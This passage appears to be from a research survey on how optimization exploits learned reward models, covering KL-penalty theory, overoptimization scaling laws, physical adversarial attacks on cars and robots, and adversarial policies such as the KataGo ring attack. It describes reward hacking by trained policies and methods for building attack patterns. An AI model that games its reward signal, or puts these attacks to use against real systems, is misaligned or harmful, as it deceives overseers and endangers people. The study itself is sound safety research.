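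Best-of-n sampling has a KL cost as well, even though nobody trains anything. Rank all the outputs of the starting policy by score, and let u be the fraction of them that a given output beats. A single draw is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1, while the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), and since log u averages −1/n for the best of n draws, it comes to

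KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Picking the best of 100 outputs gives a KL divergence of 3.6 nats from the starting policy. The best of 1,000 gives 5.9, and the best of 60,000 gives 10.0. The density n·uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, so best-of-n cannot make any output more than n times as likely as it was at the start. It selects only once, so it cannot raise the probability further in stages. An output that starts at one in ten billion stays below one in 100,000 even when n is 60,000.

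### Heavy tails and light tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether the KL penalty protects a policy from errors in its reward model. The paper writes the learned score U as the true value V plus an error X. The answer depends on how common very large errors are among the starting policy's outputs. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise.

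Their first theorem shows that, for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, some other distribution exceeds any chosen average score while staying within any chosen KL divergence of the original, however small. The proof moves a small probability c/t to scores above a high threshold t. This raises the average by about c or more, and the KL divergence goes to zero as t grows.

Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. Scores above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to one in a thousand increases the average score by about 1.5 and requires a KL divergence of 0.013 nats. Scores above one million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Raising that to one in a million also increases the average score by about 1.5, but requires only 0.00003 nats.

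This trick fails when the tail is light. By the second theorem, a bounded KL divergence then allows only a bounded gain, which shrinks to zero as the divergence does. If scores follow a normal distribution, for example, a divergence of 0.01 nats allows a gain of at most 0.14 standard deviations.

A third theorem extends the heavy-tailed result to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high learned score with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, yet have no more true value than it does. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

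The fourth theorem shows that if error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then the true value of the optimal policy grows without bound as the trainer relaxes the KL penalty. The last two theorems extend the heavy-tailed and light-tailed results, under slightly stronger conditions, to an optimizer that has no KL penalty and accepts any output scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, true value eventually returns to its ordinary average if the error is heavy-tailed, but keeps rising if the error has a very light tail.

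The heavy-tailed theorems show that bad policies with a tiny KL divergence exist, but not that training finds them. In the example above, the starting policy produces the outputs that the bad policy relies on once in a billion samples or once in 10¹⁸. The smaller the bad policy's KL divergence, the rarer these outputs are at the start, so a run that samples normally is less likely to sample them. Kwa and colleagues write that the outcome depends on the dynamics of training, and they consider it more likely that score and KL divergence both grow large.

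They also looked at two real reward models: a small one built on Pythia 1.4B, and Starling 7B-alpha, which had done fairly well on a standard benchmark. The Pythia model's scores on 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normal, as did Starling's on 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier. Overall, the evidence suggested light tails.

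Sampling gives little information about extreme cases, so the researchers also ran a gradient-based search over tokens for strings that Starling scores highly. The best string had a reward of 2.2377 and a log-probability of −1,339.70 under Llama, the starting policy. It has 133 tokens, so its average log-probability is about −10 nats per token, close to the −10.4 nats of a token picked uniformly from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000.

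A policy that writes this string a fraction α of the time, and otherwise behaves like the starting policy, has a KL divergence of about α·log(α/q), where q is the string's starting probability. For α at 1 percent this is 0.01 × (1,339.70 − 4.61), or 13.35 nats. Kwa and colleagues report a gain of 0.02571 in average reward, but the calculation they print, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), gives 0.019. The reported gain follows only if the average reward of ordinary text was −0.3329, so a minus sign seems to be missing. Either gain is tiny. Drawing about 1.7 million responses per prompt and keeping the best would produce the same KL divergence of 13.35 nats. If scores are normally distributed, that best response would score around five standard deviations above the average. By the formula for the optimal policy, β would have to be below about 0.002 for the string to become as likely as a typical response.

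This is good evidence that a KL penalty keeps a policy away from that particular string, but weaker evidence about reward models in general, because a single search of 1,000 iterations may have missed much better strings. Zhang and colleagues' policy with a scrambled vocabulary did find gibberish that another reward model scored far above good answers.

The other weak point is the assumption that error is independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues think fails in practice. In their example, true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes large, normally distributed errors on middling outputs but none on very good or very bad ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at each level of true value. Yet nearly all the highest scores belong to middling outputs with large positive errors, so as selection gets stronger, the average true value of the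 selected outputs returns to the overall average.

### Low test error, high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that a reward model is safe to optimize only if its test error is low enough, and that the required level is usually too low to achieve. They measure the damage as regret, the gap between the true reward that a policy earns and the most that any policy could earn. For any fixed test error, there are data distributions on which a reward model can have that error while its optimal policy has high regret.

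Test error is an average, so large errors on very rare responses barely change it. Suppose a family of bad responses makes up one billionth of the data. A reward model can overrate all of them by 1,000 points and add only a millionth of a point to its average error. Lukas Fluri's online summary gives the example of a chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space is so rare in the data that the reward model can score it highly while barely increasing its test error.

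The KL penalty for leaving the starting policy does not remove this possibility. Another theorem in the paper covers training on human comparisons with this penalty. If every prompt has at least one bad response to which the starting policy gives a low enough probability, a reward model can predict the comparisons almost perfectly while the best policy under the penalty still has high regret. A language model gives tiny probabilities to almost all possible responses, so the condition probably holds in practice.

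These are worst-case results, and Fluri and colleagues leave open how often real training produces such a reward model. They also assume a policy that optimizes the learned reward almost perfectly, without considering how training gets it there. When a policy learns from its own samples, a rarer error is less likely to appear in the test set, but the policy is also less likely to find it. The dangerous errors are on responses that are too rare to show up in testing but have milder versions that the policy does sample. The emoji answer could be one of these responses if the reward model also slightly favored a single emoji.

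### How soon optimization goes wrong in practice

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) provides an early measurement from best-of-n sampling. The researchers generated many solutions to each school mathematics problem and submitted the one that a 6-billion-parameter verifier ranked highest. Results improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to decline. The researchers suggest that beyond that point, the risk of finding solutions that fool the verifier outweighed the benefit of further search. The formula above gives only 5.0 nats for picking the best of 400 solutions, so the verifier must have had flaws that ordinary sampling finds within a few hundred attempts.

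Verifiers have improved a great deal since, but a more accurate one isn't always harder to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared a verifier with the model it was fine-tuned from. The verifier was more accurate on the policy's answers (97.9 against 93.3 percent), but it accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 63 percent of problems, against 13 percent for the original model. On hard problems, the policy learned to exploit the verifier in all three runs and the original model in one.

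Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, produced the best-known curves. Human judgments are too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the role of the human. Its labels served to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized against the small models and watched the large model's score, which they call the gold reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

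best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger reward models had smaller values of b and so lost less from further optimization. The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula with data up to n = 1,000 and then checked that it predicted the results up to 60,000.

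Reinforcement learning reached the same gold reward as best-of-n at a far larger KL divergence from the starting policy. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy that the last step produced, so the policy can move in stages to outputs that it would never have sampled at first. Without a penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. But a large KL doesn't show that a policy has found an exploit, because some of the drift has nothing to do with the reward. Gao and colleagues make this point, and add that a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a lot.

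In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty did not change the gold reward at any given KL divergence, so the penalty acted like stopping the run early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings, and it should count as an early finding because they used models from the GPT-3 era.

Later work has found curves of the same general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted those results, with about half the error of a quadratic curve.

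Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If K is the KL budget and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and log M. Their theory treats responses as independent draws from a normal distribution, which has light tails. Under that assumption, a KL budget well above log M brings no further gain and risks overoptimization, and collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the useful budget by only about 2.3 nats.

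To test this, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, the peak gain followed the square root of log M with an R² of 0.992. Log M fit almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, so the test separates the two poorly, though it clearly rules out growth proportional to M or √M. Both optimizers choose among or reweight 8,192 responses per prompt from the starting policy. The experiments therefore don't show whether the same law holds for reinforcement learning, which can move in stages to responses outside any such pool.

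## Do adversarial inputs survive when they must be made in the physical world?

Many adversarial inputs survive in the physical world, but they usually need larger changes and often fail against complete systems. Attackers who print or build adversarial objects choose the pattern but cannot set each pixel, because the printer, light, distance and camera angle determine which pixels reach the network. A robot trained against a learned objective faces a similar but tighter limit, since it can change the camera's picture only by changing the scene.

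### Photographs of printed pages

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran the first test on Inception-v3. They altered ImageNet photographs, printed them on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and cropped out the pictures with a program. They did nothing to prepare the images for the printer or the camera.

Some of the images came from the one-step gradient attack, and others from a stronger attack that takes many small steps toward the label the classifier considers least likely. Both could change each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The one-step attack reduced accuracy to about 36 percent whether the classifier received the image file or a photograph of the printout. Accuracy on photographs of unaltered printouts was 80 percent. The many-step attack reduced accuracy to 1 percent on the files, but accuracy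 on the photographs was 60 percent, compared with 71 percent on photographs of unaltered printouts. Printing and photographing undid 72 percent of the many-step attack's successes but only 12.5 percent of the one-step attack's.

The many-step attack survived photography less often when Kurakin and colleagues kept only images that the classifier mislabeled with at least 80 percent confidence. Photographing those images undid 87.5 percent of the attack's successes. The researchers suggest that very high confidence often depends on fine adjustments between pixels, which a camera blurs away. The input that scores highest as an exact file may therefore be a poor choice when noise alters it before it reaches the network.

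### The dispute of 2017

Kurakin and colleagues had pointed the phone more or less straight at the page. A camera on a car photographs a sign from many distances and angles, and Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this variation defeats the attack. They altered pictures of 100 stop signs to make YOLO, a network that finds and labels the objects in a whole scene, miss them. From half a meter away, YOLO found 29 percent of the printed signs altered by a many-step attack, compared with 65 percent of the unaltered ones. From 1.5 meters, it found 27 percent of the altered signs and 28 percent of the unaltered ones.

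They also drove a car toward larger printed signs fixed to a real stop sign. YOLO rarely mislabeled the altered ones. In one video it labeled a sign as a sports ball in two frames and correctly in all the others. A car could correct errors like that by taking a majority vote over frames.

This was weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. At 1.5 meters YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs, so the attack had few detections left to prevent. The attack also spread its effort over all of YOLO's outputs, including irrelevant ones, as the researchers acknowledge. One of their attacks on a separate sign classifier worked better from farther away, probably because its pattern was coarser. But the researchers were right to ask whether anyone could build a pattern that works from most viewpoints.

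OpenAI replied within five days, according to the news site Quartz. The reply, *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), first confirmed the objection. Inception-v3 labeled an altered photograph of a cat as a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the label "tabby cat". On an image 299 pixels wide, that adds about half a pixel. Athalye then optimized the picture over random zooms, rotations, shifts and noise, and the new version kept its wrong label under all of them.

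### Optimizing over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed this into a general method that they call expectation over transformation. Let x be the original image or surface pattern, x′ the altered one, and t a random transformation, such as a change of angle or lighting. Let P(c | t(x′)) be the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen label c after the transformation. An ordinary attack raises log P(c | x′). The new method looks for the x′ that maximizes

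E[ log P(c | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ distance( t(x′), t(x) ) ]

where both averages run over the transformations and λ sets how much a visible change costs. At each step the attacker samples some transformations, computes the gradient through each one and averages the results. The transformation can even be the rendering of a solid object. For a fixed pose and light, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of points on the object's surface pattern plus a constant, so the gradient passes back to the pattern easily.

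The linear scorer from the first section, whose score an attacker can raise by 10 with a change of 0.01 to each input, helps to explain why this works and why it requires larger changes. Suppose that each of 100 camera views pairs the points of a printed pattern with the scorer's weights in an unrelated order. A pattern that matches every sign in one view raises the score by 10 in that view and by about nothing in the other 99. Averaging the gradients pushes each point in whichever direction helps in more views than it hurts. The resulting pattern raises the score by about 0.8 in every view, so the attacker has to make every change about twelve times as large to get back to 10. Views of a real object have much more in common than this, so the increase needed should be smaller.

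Athalye and colleagues used the method to 3D-print a turtle that Inception-v3 labeled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints. It gave another wrong label in 16 and a correct one in 2. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso got that label in 59 photographs and a correct one in 10.

Measured by color difference per pixel, the changes to simulated 3D objects had to be about a hundred times as large as those to flat images. Some ranges of transformation are too wide for any pattern to survive. For example, no pattern survives if every pixel is replaced with a random value.

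The turtle is stronger evidence against the objection about angle than against the one about distance. The simulated camera distance varied only between 2.5 and 3.0 units during optimization, while Lu and colleagues had tripled theirs. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) also describes such objects as misclassified from different angles at a roughly fixed distance.

### Stickers on a stop sign

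Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tested a much wider range of distances. They optimized a perturbation over real photographs of a stop sign taken under varied conditions and over simulated changes. Their objective also penalized colors that a printer cannot reproduce, and a mask confined the perturbation to a few patches that could pass for graffiti. A classifier labeled the stop sign with the resulting black and white stickers as a 45 mph speed limit in all 15 laboratory positions, which ranged from 5 to 40 feet, and in 84.8 percent of the frames sampled from a car approaching at up to 20 mph.

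However, the researchers had cropped each frame to the sign by hand. When they cropped the frames semi-randomly instead, the attack produced the chosen label about 70 percent of the time.

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) then tested two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same pictures and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. A classifier gets a picture that contains little besides the sign, while a detector must first locate the sign and never frames it exactly. Lu and colleagues argued that this close cropping had removed most of the effect of distance and angle.

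Less than a year later, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) refuted this objection. Its attack included changes in the sign's size and position in the optimization and lowered the highest stop-sign probability that YOLO gave anywhere in the scene. YOLO missed a poster version of the sign in 85.6 percent of frames indoors and 72.5 percent outdoors, and a version with stickers in 85 percent indoors and 63.5 percent outdoors. The poster also hid the sign from Faster R-CNN, which the attack was not optimized against, in 85.9 percent of frames indoors but only 40.2 percent outdoors.

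None of these patterns is subtle. *ShapeShifter* (2018), which describes another attack on Faster R-CNN, says that a person would probably notice the changes. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) notes that putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it down is easier than the sticker attack.

Printing alone doesn't seem to require such visible changes. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the print-and-photograph experiment, but computes the attack's loss from the network's predictions on the photographs. Changes of at most 16 brightness levels out of 255 then reduced accuracy to zero in many cases. The camera's view was again nearly fixed, so large changes are probably needed mostly to make an attack work from many viewpoints.

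### Tests on commercial cars

The best field test on cars, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), found that attacks that succeed against research networks mostly fail against commercial systems. The team tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published attacks that hide stop signs or speed limit signs, and built each one against two public detectors because the carmakers' own networks are secret. They drove toward the signs at 5 mph on sunny afternoons.

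Of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in all three, and both hid a stop sign from the same car model. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with the average of 51.6 percent that the original papers reported for attacks on networks they had not optimized against. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success in real driving, but against a single commercial system.

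Wang and colleagues found a likely reason. In three of the four cars, the system stored a sign as soon as it detected it and kept it until the car had passed the spot, even if the researchers then hid the sign for a full minute. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If the attack works at 90 percent of moments and the car gets 20 independent chances to detect the sign, the probability that the sign stays hidden is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. An attack that makes a fake sign appear needs to succeed only once, so one that works at 10 percent of moments would succeed 88 percent of the time over the same 20 chances.

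Storage can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth car stored nothing and all six attacks on it failed too. The patterns may not have carried over from the public detectors to that car's network.

Several newer demonstrations test only one component of a system. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a pedestrian holds a printed pattern in front of a car moving at about 7 km/h, and a detector run on the video misses the person completely. When the pedestrian holds blank paper, the detector finds them with more than 90 percent confidence. But *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that hid objects from a detector more than 70 percent of the time could still fail to affect the full driving system.

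*Beyond Crash* (2026) tests the whole loop with a small sequence of patterns shown on a phone screen. The attackers optimized the patterns to work under changes in brightness, contrast, scale and blur. The patterns steered a physical test vehicle left, right and straight as intended in both environments tested.

*Off the Rails* (2026) attacks the closest case to a learned objective, the learned scoring component inside driving planners. On one recorded drive, an optimized patch succeeded against all four planners, while a random texture had no systematic effect. Across all the drives tested, however, patches lowered one planner's driving score by at most 3.3 percent, although direct changes to its input pixels harmed it substantially. *Off the Rails* attributes the small effect to the limits of what a single patch can do and doesn't treat it as evidence that the planner is robust.

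### Robots that follow written instructions

The newest targets are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Their failures outside simulation are well documented. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a real robot attempted each of two tasks 50 times with an adversarial patch and 50 times without it. The patch lowered its success rate from 72 to 12 percent on one task and from 58 to 8 percent on the other.

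*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) also describes a patch that made a real robot fail in all of the few attempts tested. It suggests that effects may be weaker on real machines because smoothing of the arm's path and slack in the mechanism can partly make up for bad decisions.

Some of the damage comes from putting any unfamiliar object in view. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this in simulation in *One Patch, Many Policies*. One robot policy completed 95.5 percent of its tasks without a patch, 62.25 percent with a random patch and 32.5 percent with their best patch. On one of the four groups of tasks, a version of their optimized patch did no better than the random one. A second policy, which they had not optimized against, lost less than 7 points to a random patch, but the optimized patch cut its success rate from 99 to about 42 percent. The 50-trial experiment on the real robot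 compared the patch only with no patch, so an unknown part of the drop in that experiment may be due to the presence of an unfamiliar object.

Nearly all these attackers used gradients, but Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used only scores in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*. They optimized the surface pattern of a ball with a radius of 3 cm, randomly changing all 49,152 color values in each step and comparing the results of two simulated attempts. The ball reduced the average success rates of two models by 31.2 to 39.9 percent in simulation, and 81 to 82 percent of that effect carried over to a real two-armed robot. The attack needed 500 steps for each pairing of model and task, or about a week on one GPU.

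### How much of this applies to a policy

Physical constraints removed many adversarial inputs but not all, and the first to go were those that depended on exact pixel values. A policy's training should filter exploits in a similar way. If the light and the camera position vary between attempts, reinforcement learning maximizes the average score across those variations. This protects the objective against an exploit that a slight zoom would undo, because it scores little on average, but an exploit that works from most angles still gets reinforced.

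Losing subtlety matters less for a policy than for an attacker. Attackers try to keep their changes small because people might notice them, but a policy's changes only need to be small if somebody checks its outputs or the training objective penalizes the change.

The results on commercial cars also suggest that the way a system combines scores over time can matter as much as the network. If a robot earns its reward whenever any single frame looks like success, one misleading view is enough, just as a fake road sign may only need to fool a car briefly. If every frame from several cameras has to look right, the exploit has to work throughout, as it does when hiding a real sign. Requiring every frame to look right would be a simple precaution, though nobody seems to have tested this on robot reward models.

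The attackers had two advantages that a robot in training usually lacks. They could refine their inputs in advance, often with gradients from the target network or a similar one. Yang and colleagues' ball shows that scores are enough only if the attacker can make many simulated attempts. The attackers could also print whatever they liked. The patch that Liu and colleagues optimized has 7,500 independent color values. The policy they used to design it outputs 224 numbers at a time (seven for each of 32 time steps), and these can only move an arm and whatever it touches.

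A robot arm is therefore more like the attacker in the first section who had twenty fixed patterns to choose from. Its gain depends on whether some arrangement of the arm and the objects happens to match an error in the reward model. Such matches do occur, as with the robotic reward model that passed attempts on the wrong object. The experiments with patches, stickers and printed turtles cannot show how common these matches are, because in each a person designed the adversarial object and put it in front of the camera.

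## Can an agent trigger another network's errors through its actions alone?

A reinforcement learning agent has to discover a network's errors through its own actions, whereas someone attacking a camera with a printed pattern can design the pattern in advance. Simulated athletes have done this, and so have Go programs playing against a far stronger opponent. In newer work on robots, the network that makes the errors also supplies the agent's reward, which is much closer to training a language model against a reward model.

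### Opponents that win by falling over

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) describes attackers who had full access to Atari-playing networks and altered their inputs directly. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues allowed their attackers only to move a simulated body. They took policies that other researchers had trained for contests between two robots, such as a penalty shootout or a sumo match. These policies, the victims, had learned by playing older versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million timesteps, less than 3 percent as many. The opponent was rewarded for winning and penalized for losing or drawing, and it had no access to the victim's weights.

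In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47 percent of games. An adversarial blocker won 86 percent against the same runner without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers masked the runner's view of its opponent by replacing the positions of the blocker's joints in its input with fixed values from a typical starting position. The masked runner beat the adversarial blocker in 99 percent of games, but lost 78 percent against the ordinary blocker, which was worse than before. The adversarial blocker therefore won almost entirely through the effect of its posture on the runner's network, rather than by getting in the way.

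Training had found particular postures that made the runner fail. A strange posture alone was not enough, since opponents that lay still or moved at random won less than 1 percent of blocking and sumo games, though they won 30 to 50 percent of penalty shootouts.

The rules also limited what the attackers could do. A sumo wrestler loses if it falls, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 percent of its attempts to tackle the attacker, but against the other two victims the attacker won only 62 and 45 percent of games, less than ordinary opponents did. The attack was much less effective between four-legged robots, whose posture contributes 15 numbers to the victim's input, compared with 24 for the humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an attacker who controls more of the input does more damage. The comparison is weak evidence for this at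 best, since the two bodies differ in other ways too.

### A blind spot in KataGo

The simulated athletes were not especially good at their sports, so it was possible that only weak policies have such flaws. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and its tree search uses the network to explore possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, and with 4,096 visits per move KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

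The attacker started from a random network and could only place stones or pass. It played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position, so that its search could predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the weights or gradients. An untrained attacker would lose nearly every game against the full program, so training started with an early version of KataGo, moved on to later versions, and then gave KataGo increasing amounts of search.

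The first successful attacker used 0.13 percent as much computing power as KataGo's training. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search by leading it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

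A new attacker trained against the repaired program needed about 14 percent of KataGo's training compute and found a deeper flaw. The attacker draws KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game and often lowers the estimate only one move before the capture.

The ring attack won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo somewhat. The attacker won 82 percent of 50 games at one million visits and 72 percent of 50 games at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. With only 50 games, the last figure could easily be off by ten points. Amateur humans beat the attacker, so its wins against KataGo clearly don't come from playing Go well.

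Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 percent of games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5 percent against a third, ELF OpenGo. These rates may understate how well the attack transfers, because the attacker's search still predicted KataGo's replies and so mispredicted its new opponents' moves. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then used the ring attack without computer help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and other players have since beaten Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and two more programs in the same way. The programs share the flaw, but the trained attacker could exploit it reliably only in KataGo.

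### Three defenses and new attackers

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. This training worked against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of games against an updated KataGo that used 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* A version of KataGo from May 2024 had received over twice as much of the special training, but a new attacker still won 56 percent of games against it at 65,536 visits, using a larger ring. Another attacker exploited an unrelated flaw in a version from December 2023, setting up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and could not recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier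 position. This attacker used about 6 percent as much compute as KataGo and won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, though it won less often when KataGo searched more.

For the second defense, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training the program to beat it, for nine rounds. The final program beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, but the last attacker won 42 percent of games against it at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the program's compute and without playing the intermediate versions, won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. This training did make the program harder to beat when it searched deeply.

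The third defense replaced the type of network. KataGo's network processes the board through small sliding filters, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer instead, and an attacker adapted to it won 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. They conclude that the filters are not the cause and suspect the training method, in which a program plays only against itself.

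The two defenses that trained on an attack stopped that attack fairly easily, but none of the three held up against new attackers trained to beat them. Most of these attackers used some variation on the ring. Gleave and colleagues found the same with the simulated runner. After further training against the adversarial blocker, the runner's losses to it fell from 87 percent of games to about 10 percent. A new blocker then won at least as often as the old one originally had, this time by lying down where the runner would trip over it.

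Later work has looked for ways to find such flaws with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches, without gradients or a trained attacker, for game situations in which a policy makes mistakes.

### An opponent is not a judge

These attackers resemble a policy trained against a reward model. They learned from outcomes without using the target's gradients, and they could submit only what a body or the rules allowed. But the networks they attacked were opponents, not judges of quality. A blocker that makes the runner fall really has won, and so has a Go player that captures KataGo's stones. The attacker's reward is therefore accurate even when the victim's network is wrong, so overoptimization cannot happen as it can with a reward model, whose errors are errors in the reward itself.

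Several features of the game experiments also make exploits easier to reach than they would be in ordinary training. The Go attacker could choose hundreds of moves in response to KataGo's replies, while a reward model often returns one number for a finished answer. The attacker started from a random network, partly to encourage exploration, and trained without a KL penalty. KataGo's strength increased gradually, which gave the attacker intermediate successes to learn from. A policy trained against a fixed reward model has such successes only if milder versions of an exploit also score well.

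Beating KataGo by playing better Go would take an enormous amount of training, so exploiting a flaw was a far easier way to win. A chatbot, however, can usually earn a decent reward by writing a good answer, so training favors an exploit only if it scores higher. The game attackers are therefore closer to the policies that Bukharin and colleagues trained specifically to find flaws than to policies that ran into flaws during ordinary training.

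### Training inside a learned simulator

The resemblance is closer when a network generates the agent's whole environment. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, recorded 10,000 episodes of random play for each game and trained a network on them to predict what would happen next. In one game, a scene from the shooter Doom, the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. The network predicted each next frame, in compressed form, and whether the player would die. The agent's reward was the number of steps it survived, up to 2,100, so it also earned reward when the network wrongly predicted survival.

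Ha and Schmidhuber trained a very simple controller in this simulator with an evolutionary method, which tries many variants of the controller and uses only their total scores. In early experiments, the controller learned to move so that the simulated monsters never fired during some episodes. When a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving. The controller also received the simulator's internal state as input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

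The researchers' remedy was to make the simulator more random. A setting called temperature controls how much its predictions vary, and they trained a controller at each of five temperatures. A random policy survives for about 210 steps in the real game.

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the simulator | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
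| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

In the top row, where the temperature is 0.1, the simulated monsters don't fire whatever the agent does, according to *World Models* (2018), a longer version of the paper. Any controller would get a nearly perfect score there without learning anything, so the row doesn't show an agent exploiting its simulator, though researchers often cite it as an example. The fireballs that vanished when the agent moved are better evidence of an exploit, but Ha and Schmidhuber don't report how often this happened.

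The results at higher temperatures fit what the physical attacks showed. A trick that works only when the simulator makes one particular prediction earns little reward on average once the predictions vary. Too much randomness made the game too hard to learn, and performance in the real game fell again.

Learned simulators have since become a common way to train robots, and they have the same problem. *WoVR* (2026) reports that a simulator's errors build up over a long simulated attempt until it shows a success that would not have happened, which reinforcement learning then rewards. It therefore starts some attempts close to the critical moment of the task, so that errors have less time to build up. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a second network to estimate how reliable each simulated attempt is and gives unreliable ones less influence on the policy, which improved results on a standard set of simulated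 robot tasks. The second network learned from hand-designed signals, such as inconsistent depth, so it may miss other kinds of error. According to *WoVR+* (2026), existing methods either ignore reliability or address only one aspect of it.

### Robots scored by vision models

Programmers often cannot write a reward for a real robot, so a growing number of researchers use a network that watches a video of the attempt and scores it against a written instruction. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained such a network on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. For each frame, the network predicts how far the task has progressed and whether it is complete. It also learns to pick the better of two attempts.

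General-purpose vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can also score a robot's attempt at a task without special training, but they make serious mistakes. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), a robot was still holding a toy monkey above a towel at the end of the video, and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the attempt five out of five. It gave two out of five to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

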